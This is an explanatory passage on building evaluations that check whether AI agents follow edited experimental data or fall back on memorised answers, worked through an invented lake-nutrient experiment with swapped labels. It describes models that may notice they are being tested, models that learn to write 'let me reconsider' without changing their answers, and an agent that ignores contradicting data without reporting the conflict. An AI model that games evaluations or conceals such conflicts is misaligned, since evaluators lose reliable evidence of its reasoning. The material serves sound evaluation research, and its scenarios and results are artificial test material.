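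A better test of an explanation is whether it predicts what the model will do when something changes. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an agent investigates odd behaviour by editing the prompt and sampling new responses. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function's output in 26 of 30 responses. The agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" were misleading the model. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues also gave an agent three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions of the effects of edits, so for now there is no good substitute for running the experiment.

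### A test built around one question

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether agents can tell from an experiment which nutrient limits the growth of algae in a lake. Ecologists filled 60 bottles with lake water. They added phosphorus to 12 of them, nitrogen to 12, iron to 12 and silicon to 12, and left 12 alone. A week later they measured the chlorophyll in each bottle. Textbooks often name phosphorus as the limiting nutrient in lakes, so an agent could guess the answer. (The experiment and all its numbers are invented.)

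The evaluator words the question so that only this file can settle it: "In these bottles, which added nutrient increased algal growth the most?" The next step is to check that the file does settle it. The phosphorus bottles average 18 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre, the nitrogen bottles 11 and the rest about 10. Bottles with the same treatment typically differ from their average by 4, so the standard error of the difference between phosphorus and nitrogen is

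$$4\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{12}}\approx 1.6$$

The observed difference of 7 is more than four times as large. If it had been 2, "cannot tell" would have been a reasonable answer to the original question. The evaluator also asks a colleague to analyse the file independently, in case another sensible method gives a different answer.

Each agent first gets the question without the file and must give its best guess. It then gets one of four versions of the file, and "cannot tell" is always one of the answer options.

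| Version | What the evaluator does | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Leaves the measurements as they are | Phosphorus |
| Neutral | Reorders the rows and renumbers the bottles | Phosphorus |
| Withdrawn | Shuffles the treatment labels until no nutrient stands out | Cannot tell |
| Reversed | Swaps the phosphorus and nitrogen labels | Nitrogen |

Deleting the phosphorus bottles would be simpler, but the agent could then choose phosphorus by elimination. Shuffling prevents this but is harder for the agent to notice. In the synthetic genetics problems used by Zhang and Li, the Claude agents flagged missing patient samples in 78% of runs but never flagged shuffled genotypes. Instead, they fitted a model and reported no effect. That is a reasonable response to shuffled data, so the evaluator should also accept "no nutrient had a clear effect".

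The evaluator then renames the nutrients K, L, M and N and repeats the no-data, original, withdrawn and reversed runs, to distinguish a lack of skill from the influence of prior knowledge.

That makes nine conditions, and 20 runs of each come to 180 runs per agent. Twenty runs still give only a rough estimate, because 10 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. The results also may not hold for other questions, so a real benchmark would need dozens of them. Once each question has had a few runs, the money is usually better spent on adding questions than on repeating them.

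The evaluator also tests the explanation by holding back one result. The phosphorus was added as potassium phosphate, so the potassium might have fed the algae. Another 12 bottles received potassium chloride instead. Before seeing the result, the agent has to predict whether algae grew more in these bottles than in the untreated ones. If phosphorus was responsible, the algae should not have grown more.

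The grader needs a separate key for each version. Before relying on an LLM judge, the evaluator gives it pairs of runs on the reversed data and checks that it prefers the run in each pair that answered nitrogen. Lake ecologists also answer the same questions from the same files, without knowing which files the evaluator has edited. No ecologist should see two versions of one question, because the swap would be obvious. An evaluation with a single question therefore needs a new group of ecologists for each version, but with many questions one group could answer them all, seeing one version of each.

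### Two agents with the same accuracy

The invented results below are for two agents and for groups of 20 ecologists.

| Number out of 20 | Agent A | Agent B | Ecologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose phosphorus without data | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Choose phosphorus on original data | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| Choose phosphorus on neutral data | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| Answer "cannot tell" or "no clear effect" on withdrawn data | 17 | 3 | 16 |
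| Choose nitrogen on reversed data | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Keep phosphorus on reversed data and report the conflict | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Keep phosphorus on reversed data and mention no conflict | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Follow reversed data with names hidden | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Predict the potassium bottles correctly | 17 | 17 | 18 |

Both agents would score 95% on an ordinary benchmark. They also do equally well when asked for the textbook answer, and both can analyse the file when the names are hidden. They differ when the file contradicts the textbook answer. If the agents were alike, a gap as large as 16 to 4 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

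The agents' predictions about potassium don't distinguish them, because phosphorus was the cause and Agent B's memory gave it the right explanation as well as the right answer. Testing an explanation under new conditions is most useful when the familiar explanation is wrong.

Someone with a new lake wants to know how much to learn from an agent's answer. When the data point to phosphorus, both agents answer phosphorus 95% of the time. When the data point to nitrogen, Agent A still answers phosphorus in 4 of 20 runs and Agent B in 16 of 20. The likelihood ratios are

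$$\frac{0.95}{0.20}=4.75 \quad\text{for A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.95}{0.80}\approx 1.19\quad\text{for B}$$

If the two nutrients seemed equally likely beforehand, an answer of "phosphorus" from Agent A raises the probability of phosphorus from 50% to 83%, while the same answer from Agent B raises it only to 54%.

### When distrust is sensible

An agent may reasonably suspect that someone mixed up the labels in the reversed file, so the design reduces the risk of failing it unfairly in three ways. Nitrogen does limit growth in some lakes, which makes the reversed result surprising but believable, unlike a finding that a rod-cell gene is active in cones. The table has separate counts for runs that report the conflict and runs that don't mention it. The ecologists' answers also show how much distrust is normal. Five of the 20 kept phosphorus and explained why, so an agent that does this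 in three runs is not being stubborn.

The evaluator can also let the agent check its suspicion by including in each file a log of which stock solution went into which bottle. In the reversed version, the log matches the labels. In a fifth version, the labels are wrong and the log shows the mistake, so the right answer is still phosphorus. An agent that always trusts the textbook will fail the reversed version, and one that always trusts the labels will fail the fifth, so an agent has to check the log to pass both.

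### When an agent can detect the edit

Swapping two labels can leave other evidence of the change. If the file also lists the phosphorus dissolved in each bottle, the bottles now labelled "nitrogen" will have far too much of it. The evaluator has to change every such column or leave it out of all the versions. The neutral version helps detect clues left by the editing software, because an agent that reacts to those clues should react to them in the neutral version too. But it can't reveal a clue that only the swap creates. To check for those, the evaluator could give another agent an original and a reversed file and ask which one someone has altered. If the agent picks correctly much more than half the time, and its reason goes beyond surprise at the nitrogen result, the edit needs more work.

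Models may also suspect they are being tested for other reasons. Gema and colleagues used an LLM judge to flag runs in which a model's reasoning seemed to show awareness of being evaluated. Excluding those runs, which made up 2.7% of the runs with user messages and 0.9% of those with tools, barely changed the gap between the two kinds of run. However, this check depends on the written reasoning, so it misses a model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

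The most convincing reply is to include some unedited files. An evaluator could give the agent data from real lakes where nitrogen turned out to be limiting. These lakes differ from the first one in many ways, so their data don't replace a matched pair of files. But if an agent follows the edited data and ignores equally surprising real data, or the reverse, the evaluator will know that the edits are affecting the result.

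### When the test becomes a training target

Once a test is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or not. A process score that rewards signs of revision is especially vulnerable, because a model can learn to write "this contradicts my hypothesis, let me reconsider" without changing its answers. The two "Alternatively, maybe" steps show how hard this would be for a judge to notice. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers might similarly train models to mention hints without making the rest of the reasoning more faithful. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on tests with planted hints, but by only 2 points on a broader set of questions.

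Scoring the answers under edited data is safer, since an agent can't pass by changing its wording alone. It could still memorise published files, so the evaluator should keep some questions private and write new ones regularly. The agent could also learn a crude rule, such as always trusting the file over the textbook. The version with wrong labels and a correct log would catch an agent that follows this rule, at least until developers train on that version too.

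Training on such tests is fine if it teaches an agent to follow evidence in general. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, and the models also improved on kinds of test that the training had not included. An evaluator can check whether an agent has learned the general skill by keeping one kind of edit out of the published test. If the published questions only swap labels, the private ones might change the measurements or remove the untreated bottles. An agent that has learned to analyse the data should do about as well on the private questions as on the published ones, but one that has only learned to spot swapped labels would do much worse.
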